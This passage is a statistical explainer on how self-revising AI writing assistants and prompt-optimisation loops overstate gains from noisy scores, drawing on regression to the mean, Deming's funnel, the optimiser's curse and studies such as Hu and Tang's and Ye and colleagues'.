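A standard remedy for small counts is *shrinkage*, which moves each rule's average toward the average of all rules, and moves it further when the rule has fewer applications. The amount depends on how much rules truly differ. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true quality between rules, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single score. The *reliability* of an average over $n$ applications is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

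$$R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The best estimate for a rule is then the overall average plus $R$ times the rule's observed distance from it. If $\tau$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is 1.5, four applications give

$$R = \frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.5625} = 0.22$$

A rule that scores 1.4 points below average in a few applications is probably only about 0.3 below, and there is a 19% chance that it is better than average. The friendly closing, which scored 0.9 below average over eight applications, is also probably about 0.3 below. Reliability reaches 0.5 at 14 applications and 0.84 at 72.

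If all rules have the same number of applications, shrinkage changes their estimates but not their order. If the numbers differ, it can reverse the order. For example, a rule that scored 1.0 above the average over four applications has a shrunken estimate of +0.22, while a rule that scored 0.5 above the average over 40 applications has one of +0.37 and ranks higher.

EvolveR's formula is also a kind of shrinkage, but it pulls only weakly, and toward 0.5 instead of the system's own average. It gives the success rate observed over four uses a weight of 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, whereas the writing assistant's figures justify 0.22. If principles succeed 40% of the time on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the formula should add 23 imaginary uses with 9.2 successes instead of two uses with one success.

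RuleChef uses a more cautious measure, the Wilson lower bound, to rank two patterns that have equal priority but disagree about the same piece of text. The bound is a pessimistic estimate of the true success rate given the number of trials. The next table compares the three calculations, with the bound at the usual 95% level.

| Record | EvolveR's formula | Wilson lower bound | Shrunk toward 40% |
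|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Kovács and colleagues give an example of why the number of matches matters. One pattern for quantities was right on both of its matches in the selection set. On test data it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions, and its F1 was only 5.7 out of 100. Another pattern, for case numbers, had a lower precision of 0.86 but 22 correct matches. The Wilson bound ranks the second pattern higher. Ranking by this bound is sensible when a false match does serious harm, but it puts every new rule near the bottom, however good the rule is.

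The assistant also has to estimate $\tau$, which it can't do well from 20 rules with four applications each. If $\tau$ is 0.4, the variance of the 20 averages should be about 0.72, of which 0.56 is random error and 0.16 comes from real differences between the rules. But a variance computed from 20 values has a standard error of about a third of its size, here 0.23, which is larger than the 0.16. At this stage the assistant cannot tell whether its rules differ at all. Shrinkage also doesn't correct for the effects of a rule's companions and cases. If a rule's average is low because it handles hard letters, more applications will raise the average's reliability and pull the estimate toward that misleading average.

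### Waiting for evidence or going to get it

The simplest safeguard is to require a minimum number of applications before the assistant may delete a rule. With a minimum of 30, the standard error of a rule's average falls to 0.27. Deleting whichever rule comes last would still be unsafe, because the lowest of 20 equally good rules would be about 0.5 below the average by chance. The assistant should therefore also require a margin, for instance deleting a rule only if its shrunken estimate is at least 0.3 below the rest.

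A rule that makes drafts 0.5 points worse will spoil 30 of them before the assistant can remove it, which takes about 100 drafts at the usual rate of use. A rule that fits only one letter in 50 needs 1,500 drafts to reach the minimum of 30 uses, and by then the office may have changed its letters. Under this policy, the list gradually fills with rarely used rules that nobody has tested. The 100-rule limit of Yang and colleagues has the opposite effect, because it removes the rules that have gone unused longest. It removed 10 rules on questions about age and raised accuracy by 2.4 points, and it removed 15 on questions about nationality and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Both gains were smaller than the one on the disability questions, where it removed 39 rules. Those sets contained many similar questions, so a rule that went unused for long probably had little more to contribute. In an office,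 however, a rule about appeals against a refused claim may go unused for months and then matter a great deal.

The assistant can also gather the evidence by deliberately trying under-used rules. It might reserve one of the six places in each draft for a suitable rule with few applications. Bringing ten such rules from four applications to 30 would take 260 drafts, and those letters would lose an average of 0.2 points each if the rules on trial were that much worse than the ones they displaced. Running the trials on old requests avoids sending readers weaker letters but requires extra drafts and scores. Deactivated rules also need such trials if the assistant is to bring them back.

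A trial gives more information if chance decides which drafts get the rule. Whenever a rule fits a request, the assistant can toss a coin to decide whether to apply it, and later compare the fitting requests with and without the rule. Hard cases and good or bad companion rules then fall about equally on both sides, so they add random error but no longer favour one side. Detecting an effect of 0.5 points at two standard errors takes about 144 fitting requests, 72 on each side. This is more than the 86 drafts needed to switch one rule on and off on the same requests, but with a separate coin for each rule, the same drafts can test all the rules that fit them. The drawback is that the assistant leaves out good rules half the time during the trial. An office that does not want to send such letters can let chance leave the rule out less often, say one time in ten, but drafts without the rule then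 accumulate slowly, and the same precision takes about 400 fitting requests.

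## How rewriting in response to random scores adds variation

Coin-toss trials take hundreds of drafts, but many systems change a rule as soon as one draft scores badly. Suppose the writing assistant has the rule "aim for 150 words". Letters written under it vary around 150 words with a standard deviation of 20, for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. One letter is 180 words long, the judge comments that it is 30 words too long, and the assistant changes the rule to "aim for 120 words". If 150 was right, the first letter was too long only by chance, but letters written under the new rule will be 30 words too short on average.

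### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a classroom demonstration to warn managers against this kind of correction. Someone drops marbles one at a time through a funnel aimed at a target and marks where each one lands. The marbles scatter around the target even if the funnel never moves. Deming compared leaving the funnel alone with three ways of moving it after each drop. According to *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007), his aim was "to demonstrate the unbelievable losses from over adjustment".

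One way is to move the funnel from its current position by the full distance of the last miss, in the opposite direction, as the assistant did with its length rule. This doubles the variance of the landing points, as Singer and Ben-Gal (2007) report in *The Funnel Experiment*. The doubling follows from a more general formula for partial corrections. Let $x_t$ be the error in the setting at round $t$, here the number of words by which the rule's target is off, and let $e_t$ be that round's random deviation, with variance $V$. The output then misses by

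$$y_t = x_t + e_t$$

If the assistant corrects a fraction $g$ of each miss, the next setting is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - g\,y_t = (1-g)\,x_t - g\,e_t$$

The current setting depends only on earlier rounds, so it is independent of $e_t$, and the variances of the two terms add. For any $g$ between 0 and 2, the variance of the setting eventually stops changing. Calling this variance $W$ gives

$$W = (1-g)^2\,W + g^2\,V \quad\text{and so}\quad W = \frac{g}{2-g}\,V$$

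The variance of the output is the variance of the setting plus that of the new random deviation:

$$W + V = \frac{2}{2-g}\,V$$

With full correction, $g$ is 1 and the variance doubles, which raises the standard deviation of the letters from 20 words to 28. Correcting a fifth of each miss raises it only to 21. Small corrections add little variation, but if the setting was right to begin with, any correction makes the results worse.

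Another way is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. For the assistant, this would mean writing the length of each letter into the rule as the new target. Each letter then starts from the previous one's error and adds its own, so the miss after $t$ letters is

$$y_t = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_t$$

and its variance is $tV$, which grows without limit. By the 25th letter, the standard deviation is 100 words. The remaining way, which sets the funnel on the opposite side of the target from the last marble regardless of where the funnel stood before, also gets steadily worse, with the marbles swinging from side to side.

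An assistant may well copy text this way, though it is unlikely to copy word counts. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, give the example of engineers who redraw a building's plans from the previous drawings after every alteration. Small mistakes accumulate until the plans differ substantially from the building. A style guide can drift the same way if a model keeps rewriting the latest version and never returns to the original instructions.

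### Where text rules behave differently

Leaving the funnel alone works best only because nothing else in the demonstration moves. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) objects that such conditions are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. Suppose the right length for the office's letters drifts up or down by about 5 words with each letter. If the assistant never changes its rule, the standard deviation of the misses reaches 54 words after 100 letters. Correcting a fifth of each miss keeps it at about 23. Kramer and Box (1992) show in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* that the best policy depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds to a change, and costs.

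A rule with a number in it is also unusually easy to correct, because the miss shows which way to move the number and how far. If a letter written under the rule "put the request in the first sentence" scores 4, the score doesn't show how to change the rule. The rewriting model has to guess what went wrong, and its new wording may change the drafts a lot or not at all. The formula $2/(2-g)$ therefore doesn't apply to most text rules, because they have no $g$. A more realistic assumption is that each rewrite changes true quality by an unpredictable amount. If these changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, 25 rewrites will typically leave the quality about 0.5 points above or below where it started. But the average may not be zero, because a capable model can often repair a bad rule, and a good rule probably has more ways to get worse than to get better.

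If the assistant tests rewrites before committing them, it adopts only those that outscore the current rules on the 16 old requests. Suppose that the true effects of rewrites average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that the assistant tests one rewrite at a time. With the variances used earlier, about 30% of the rewrites it commits make the drafts worse, but the average committed rewrite improves them by 0.14 points. RuleChef's acceptance check likewise turned a loss from repeated patching into a gain. A test gives less protection once the rules are good, because rewrites are then more likely to make the drafts worse. If rewrites lower quality by 0.3 points on average, with the same spread, the test rejects 72% of them, but those that pass still lower quality by an average of 0.08 points.

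### Rewrites that only seem to work

A system without such a test may still compare a rule's scores before and after a rewrite. This comparison is misleading if the low scores were the reason for the rewrite. Suppose again that all 20 rules are equally good and that each has four scores of its own. The lowest average will be about 1.4 points too low by chance. The assistant rewrites that rule, but the new wording has no effect. Over its next four applications, the rule will on average score the same as the others, so it appears to have improved by about 1.4 points, and the assistant records a success.

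Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A result picked because it is extreme is usually extreme partly by luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement. In this example, the rule's new average and the 20 old ones are 21 draws from the same distribution. The new one has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the lowest, so a rewrite with no effect appears to help 95% of the time. Even a rewrite that makes drafts 0.5 points worse appears to help 86% of the time, and the average apparent gain over all such rewrites is 0.9 points.

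The effect is still large when the rules really differ. With the figures from the shrinkage example, a rule that averaged 1.4 points below the rest over four applications would typically recover 1.1 of those points over the next four if nobody rewrote it.

Deming also demonstrated this kind of mistake with a bin of red and white beads, as Olsen describes. Blindfolded "workers" dip paddles into the bin. Red beads count as defects, and the workers gain or lose rank according to how many they draw. A worker who loses rank after a bad draw will probably draw fewer red beads next time, so the demotion will seem to have worked.

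Records of past edits can also mislead the system. If the assistant shows its rewriting model a list of past edits with the scores before and after each one, most will look successful, including many that did harm. This makes the model more likely to keep editing and to make similar edits. Retrying only the question that prompted a rule, as Yang and colleagues do, has a related weakness. If the model would get that question right 60% of the time without the rule, a useless rule passes 60% of the time.

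To measure a rewrite's effect, the assistant needs fresh scores for the old rule as well as the new one. If it runs both on the same new requests, the old rule's recovery shows up in its own scores, so the assistant no longer counts it as a gain from the rewrite.

### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

If chance results shape a system's instructions, repeated runs of the same system should diverge. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a Salesforce study, using ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. The latter turns successful attempts into short procedures and gives the agent all of them on later tasks. Neither method checks whether new entries help.

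The agents worked through 812 tasks from WebArena, which uses websites such as shops, forums and maps; 910 from VisualWebArena, which also requires understanding images; and 267 from SCUBA, which uses customer-management software. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories. Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times.

On WebArena's 180 tasks for GitLab, a site for software projects, the best run without memory beat the worst by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. Across 12 groups of tasks and two methods, memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of those 17.

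A likely reason is that early results affect later tasks through the memory, much as each marble affects the next when the funnel follows the last landing point. On the map tasks, for example, the website sometimes failed to show a route, so the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Some of these estimates led to answers that passed the check, and the agent saved the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent retrieved the method later.

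Three runs are not enough to measure a spread well. If memory had no effect on the spread and the results followed a normal distribution, an increase of more than half would appear in 31% of comparisons, or about seven of the 24. An increase in 17 or more of 24 independent comparisons would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but these comparisons are not independent, because both methods share the same baseline runs. In three further runs on WebArena with GPT-5-mini, ReasoningBank had the larger spread in five of six groups, which supports the effect for that model. The evidence for other models is weak. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce.

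Task order mattered more. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard, and in that order ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 1.5 points. If memory had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear 23% of the time. With six runs instead of three, that probability was 7%. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by an average of about 4.5 points across two orders. The table gives success rates in percent, with one figure for each shuffled order.

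| Tasks and model | Method | No memory | Default order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-5-mini | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1, 49.8 |
| WebArena, GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8, 50.7 |
| WebArena, GPT-OSS-120B | ReasoningBank | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReasoningBank | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-5-mini | Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4, 52.9 |
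| VisualWebArena, GPT-5-mini | ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0, 56.4 |

On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better than the agent without memory in every task order, so shuffling does not always do harm. But random drift would raise some runs' scores and lower others, so it cannot easily explain why both methods did worse in both shuffled orders on WebArena. A more likely explanation is that many of the lessons were poor. Starting with easy tasks may fill the memory with sound lessons before the agent reaches the hard ones.

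For these results, Ye and colleagues labelled each attempt with the benchmark's own result instead of a judge's verdict, because they found such verdicts noisy and did not want them to complicate the analysis. The study therefore does not measure how much evaluator error adds to the spread or to the loss. It does show that removing the judge's errors is not enough, since chance still affects the attempts and the wording of the lessons, and a correct label can still lead to a bad lesson. This fits the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that moderate differences in the judge's accuracy hardly affected ReasoningBank.

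Another explanation Ye and colleagues offer is that the tasks and the environment were underspecified. ReasoningBank's instructions for writing memories left out the fact that the agent could act only through a browser, so the model wrote lessons recommending programming interfaces the agent could not use, or confirmation from a user who was not there. Some tasks were also ambiguous. In one, the agent had to show something that would help with teeth grinding, and the intended answer was a shop page for a mouth guard. The agent gave medical advice instead, failed, and saved a lesson to gather patient details before giving such advice.

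The benchmark's check was sometimes wrong. When asked how much a customer had spent at a shop on a certain day, the agent correctly answered $0.00. The check accepted only "0", so it marked the answer as a failure. The agent then saved advice to look for missing orders under other accounts, which it could retrieve in later tasks.

To reduce the underspecification, Ye and colleagues gave the memory-writing model the scoring criteria, the websites' error messages and a prompt that ruled out unusable suggestions. ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, still short of the 54.8% without memory. Ye and colleagues report recovering 31% of the loss, but these figures imply about 44% when the loss is measured against the agent without memory. They do not know what caused the rest. The writing assistant could not use part of this fix,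 because the scoring criteria state what a correct answer must contain, and nobody has written such criteria for the office's letters.

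## Why the best-scoring rewrite looks better than it is

Regression to the mean affects the best scores as well as the worst. When the writing assistant tries four rewrites on its 16 old requests and keeps the one with the highest average score, that rewrite is probably one of the better ones, but it was probably also lucky on those requests. Its score therefore overstates its quality, even though the score of a rewrite picked at random would be right on average.

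### The optimiser's curse

Economists and statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for managers who estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is still 0.85 on average, so a manager who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that much.

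The disappointment shrinks when the alternatives differ in true value. If their true values lie one unit apart, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they lie two units apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error that had made the effect look less than half as large in both cases. The overstatement is thus greatest when the alternatives are hard to tell apart, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm.

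The overestimate grows slowly with the number of rewrites compared. The expected maximum of four draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.03, rising to 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.04 for 30.

If every candidate has the same number of scores, choosing the highest-scoring one is still the best policy, because shrinking all the scores toward their average would not change their order. The winner's score becomes misleading when the system compares it with something that was not selected for a high score, such as the first incumbent, which nobody chose for its score on the 16 requests, or the quality the office will see on new letters.

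### A formula for the overstatement

Hu and Tang turned this reasoning into a model of a single round of rewriting. They split a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent into three parts:

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{candidate's own error} + \text{shared error}$$

The shared error comes mainly from the incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the selection set, all four candidates look better by the same amount, so the error never affects which one comes first. It averages zero on fresh cases.

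Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains among a round's candidates, $e$ the standard deviation of their own errors, and $z_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The measured gains within a round then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and the winner is expected to lead the average candidate by $z_K$ times that amount. Only part of this lead is real. The real share is

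$$h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

which is the same ratio as the reliability $R$ of a rule's average. The rest of the lead is luck, so the expected overstatement is

$$(1-h)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;z_K$$

Suppose a system tests four candidates on questions with exact answers, and the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 16 questions, the random error $e$ might be about 8 points. With 256, it would be about 2 points, because random error falls with the square root of the number of questions.

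| Cases | $e$ | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The larger set makes the reported score more accurate and also improves the choice, more than doubling the winner's real lead. Testing more candidates on the small set helps much less. Going from four candidates to 16 raises the winner's real lead from 1.1 to 1.9 points, but it also raises the overstatement from 7.7 to 13.2.

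For the writing assistant, suppose again that the true effects of rewrites average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With the variances used earlier, $e$ is about 0.29 on 16 requests. The best of four rewrites will then appear to improve the letters by 0.43 points on average but will really improve them by 0.22, about half of what the office's records show.

The result is worse when most rewrites do harm. Suppose that in the accuracy example the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points. On 16 cases, the winner will on average score 3.8 points above the incumbent but actually be 3.9 points worse. On 256 cases, it will on average score 1.3 points below the incumbent, so greedy acceptance will usually keep the incumbent.

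Greedy acceptance also accepts a rewrite only if its measured gain is above zero, which overstates the gains of accepted rewrites even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points and the error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 8 points. It will outscore the incumbent 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to have raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average.

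In the extreme case, all candidates are equally harmful. If each would lower accuracy by 5 points, and the shared error is small enough to ignore, a system that tests four of them on 16 fresh cases will commit a candidate in 71% of rounds and log each of these harmful changes as a gain. With 256 cases, it will commit one in only about 2% of rounds.

### Scoring every candidate on 600 held-out cases

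To find out which situation real systems are in, Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate, including those the loop rejected, on 600 held-out cases. The loop did not use these scores in its decisions. They estimated each candidate's true gain with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

The three tasks all had exact answers. In TREC, the model sorted questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for. In Banking77, it assigned bank customers' messages to one of 77 purposes, and in GSM8K it solved school maths problems. The starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received the current instruction, a description of the task and four cases it had got wrong, and wrote four rewrites. Most runs used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, a small, older model. In these runs, the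 loop chose among the rewrites using 256 cases.

The first rewrite often improved on the original one-sentence instruction. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round candidates did, but on Banking77 at most a quarter of the Qwen2.5 models' first attempts did. After the first round, selection was mostly among harmful changes. Only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the candidates made little difference. On TREC, 9% of later rewrites helped when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote them, and 7% when the newer Qwen3.5-4B did.

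The noise was also large. Two instructions differ in score only on cases where one produces a right answer and the other a wrong one, and a rewrite typically corrected many answers while making many others wrong. The disagreement rates that Hu and Tang report imply that a single candidate's measured gain has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points on 16 cases and about 1 to 3 points on 256 cases.

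Hu and Tang then tested the formula by randomly dividing the 600 cases into a small simulated selection set and a remainder. They picked each round's best candidate on the small set, looked up its lead over the other candidates on the remainder, and repeated this for 200 random divisions. With 16 cases in the small set, the winner's lead on the remainder was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the small set, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and small sets of 8 to 256 cases, the formula's predicted share differed from the observed share by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The formula overestimated the share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes that true effects are normally distributed. Using the actual distribution instead reduced the average error to 3.4 points.

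This test took $s$ from the held-out scores it was meant to predict. A loop in ordinary use has no such scores, but it can estimate $s$ from how much more its candidates' measured gains vary than noise would explain. On 16 cases, when Hu and Tang shrank the winners' leads by a share estimated this way, the average came within 0.6 points of the held-out average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment to managers. But the estimate from any single run was imprecise, and it can't detect errors that all the candidates share.

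In a harder test, Hu and Tang used loops that actually ran on small selection sets. They predicted how much each first-round commit's gain would be overstated, taking the average and spread of true effects from separate earlier runs and the noise from the loop's own records. For the 21 first-round commits on 16 cases, the average overstatement was 9.1 points. The model predicted 9.0 after allowing for the acceptance filter, and would have predicted 6.0 without it.

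| Setting, 16 cases | Commits | Observed overstatement | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| TREC, 7B model | 6 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 4 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 5 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| All four | 21 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

The near-perfect match in the last row is partly luck, since misses of 4 points in one direction and 6 in the other happen to cancel. The 95% interval for the average miss runs from −3.4 to +4.0 points. Hu and Tang also chose this analysis after the runs had finished. Still, the model's predictions roughly match the size of the effect and its decline as cases are added. The observed effect fell to 3.2 points with 64 cases (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3).

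### One selection set for many rounds

The formula applies only to cases that have not influenced earlier decisions. Any selection set meets this condition in the first round, but most systems keep using the same cases, so their sets no longer meet it after that.

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem well before language models. They usually check a finished model on a *holdout set*, which is a valid check because the model does not depend on those cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) how quickly this check can fail when an analyst consults the set more than once. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy.

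Their simulated analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in the training records and keeps those with a similar correlation in the holdout records. She then lets the 500 strongest vote on the label. The resulting classifier is over 63% accurate on the holdout set but 50% accurate on fresh records. Checking the attributes against the holdout set selects ones that agree with its labels by coincidence, even though the check looks like good practice. The vote adds up 500 of these small coincidences, which raise the classifier's score when it is tested on the same records. A holdout set of 10,000 records was not large enough to prevent this.

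A standard correction for the number of tests would have been enough if the analyst had written down all her classifiers in advance, but it fails here because what she tests depends on earlier results from the same records. Dwork and colleagues show that if the results so far fit into $b$ bits, they can have led her to at most $2^b$ different next steps, and the chance of a misleading result can rise by up to that factor. If a rewriting loop tests four candidates a round and the only feedback is which one won, if any, each round has five possible outcomes, and 20 rounds have $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, possible histories. The bound describes the worst case, and the increase in real loops is far smaller.

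Organisers of machine-learning competitions face the same difficulty, because entrants can submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that organisers often rounded the scores or limited submissions, with little theory of how well either worked, and proposes a leaderboard algorithm with proven guarantees. Dwork and colleagues' method mostly tells the analyst only whether the training and holdout results agree. It prevented the false 63% in their experiment, but they used a tolerance of 4 points, and on 16 cases the random error alone is larger than that.

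In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that once a prompt search has reused its test cases, the winner's score may not match what the same search would deliver on fresh ones.

### When a lucky incumbent blocks better candidates

When later rounds reuse the same cases, each new commit overstates its gain by less than the first commit's 9 points. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. After the first commit, the incumbent has itself been selected for a high score on those cases, so luck has already inflated its score, and subtracting that score reduces the overstatement.

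Suppose the writing assistant's new rules have a true score of 6.9 but averaged 7.1 on the 16 old requests, and the assistant stores the 7.1. In the next round, a candidate with a true score of 7.0 that also measures 7.0 will lose, although it is better. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. It is weaker when candidates share the current rules' luck. A rewrite that changes only one sentence may do well on the same few requests for the same accidental reasons, in which case the inflated stored score doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

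A short calculation connects single commits to the whole run. Inflation is a version's score on the selection set minus its held-out score, and each commit's overstatement is exactly the change in inflation from the old version to the new one. Adding up the commits gives

$$\text{final inflation} - \text{starting inflation} = \text{sum of the commits' overstatements}$$

When a rewrite replaced an incumbent that had already won a round, the scores in the 16-case loops overstated its gain by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the fresh-case model. With 64 cases, the overstatement was 1.9 points, compared with a predicted 3.7. Lock-in would produce this difference, though Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. The overstatements still accumulated over the rounds. Measured relative to the starting instruction, inflation with 16 cases averaged 7.6 points in the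 first three rounds and 13.6 points from the eleventh round on. With 256 cases, it rose from zero to only 1.7 points.

It is less clear whether lock-in makes the system miss real improvements. In the runs where every candidate had a held-out score, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% from the eleventh round on. The share that was better on the held-out cases fell much less, from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loop was rejecting good rewrites. But nearly all of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real. The share that was better by more than 1.8 points on the held-out cases fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the share that appeared better on the selection set.

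Drawing a new selection set every round would stop the incumbent from keeping a lucky score. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 cases and three runs. The loop committed 33 rewrites, compared with 16 when it reused the same cases, and the share that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%. Its final held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. The comparison is small, and the runs with new sets also had fewer valid candidates to choose from. But the result makes sense if most proposed rewrites are harmful, because an incumbent with a lucky score then mostly blocks harmful changes.

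### Results over whole runs

These exploratory runs had a design flaw. The loop drew its failure examples from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the rewriting model more varied examples. Hu and Tang therefore wrote down five hypotheses and ran a new study with a separate pool of failures, 600 new held-out cases and eight runs per condition. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

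| Task and model | Final inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 cases | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 cases |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

Final inflation was between 13 and 20 points with 16 cases and between 1 and 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just short of significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). This is the study's firmest result, and it also held when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rewrites for the smallest model.

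The effect on the instructions themselves was mixed. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so there may well be no effect. The results probably differ because a better measurement helps only if there are improvements to recognise. With the one-sentence TREC instruction, the small model scored about 10% and the 7B model 37%, and nearly all first rewrites helped. On GSM8K, the small model already solved more than 60% of the problems, and in the earlier runs none of its first rewrites helped.

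Hu and Tang also predicted that greedy loops with 16 cases would end with lower accuracy on Banking77 than they started with, as in the exploratory runs, where accuracy fell by 5.4 points over three seeds. The loss did not replicate. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of the runs lost accuracy. Meanwhile, scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. Anyone who looked only at the loop's own records would therefore have seen steady progress, even though the instructions had hardly changed in quality.

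An overstated gain can therefore still be a real gain. On TREC with 16 cases, the small model's final score was 17 points too high, but the instruction was still 14 points better than the original. A run can also improve overall when some of its commits do harm. With 256 cases, 16 of the larger model's 54 commits on TREC lowered held-out accuracy, but most of those losses were slight, and the runs gained 20 points overall. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

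Large real gains were easiest to find when the starting instruction was poor. With Qwen3.5-4B, the loop gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77 regardless of the size of the selection set, and almost all of the gain came from the first rewrite. To imitate an office that has already worked on its style guide, Hu and Tang restarted the loop from a competent instruction taken from the end of an earlier run. From there, only 5% of rewrites helped on TREC. On Banking77, 45% helped, but only 5% helped by more than 2 points.

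| Restart from a competent instruction | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 16 cases | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC, 256 cases | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Banking77, 16 cases | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Banking77, 256 cases | 3.6 | 2.0 |

With 16 cases, nearly all of the measured gain was false. These averages cover eight runs, and Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the first four. The added runs gave similar results, but the real advantage of the larger set is still uncertain, and the held-out loss on TREC is well within its standard error of 2.7 points.

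### Overstated gains in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang built the simple loops above for the purpose. They also tested two prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. Both optimisers use the validation set as the selection set. The next table shows GEPA's results after 1,000 scored outputs, averaged over five runs.

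| Task | Validation cases | Gain on the validation set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

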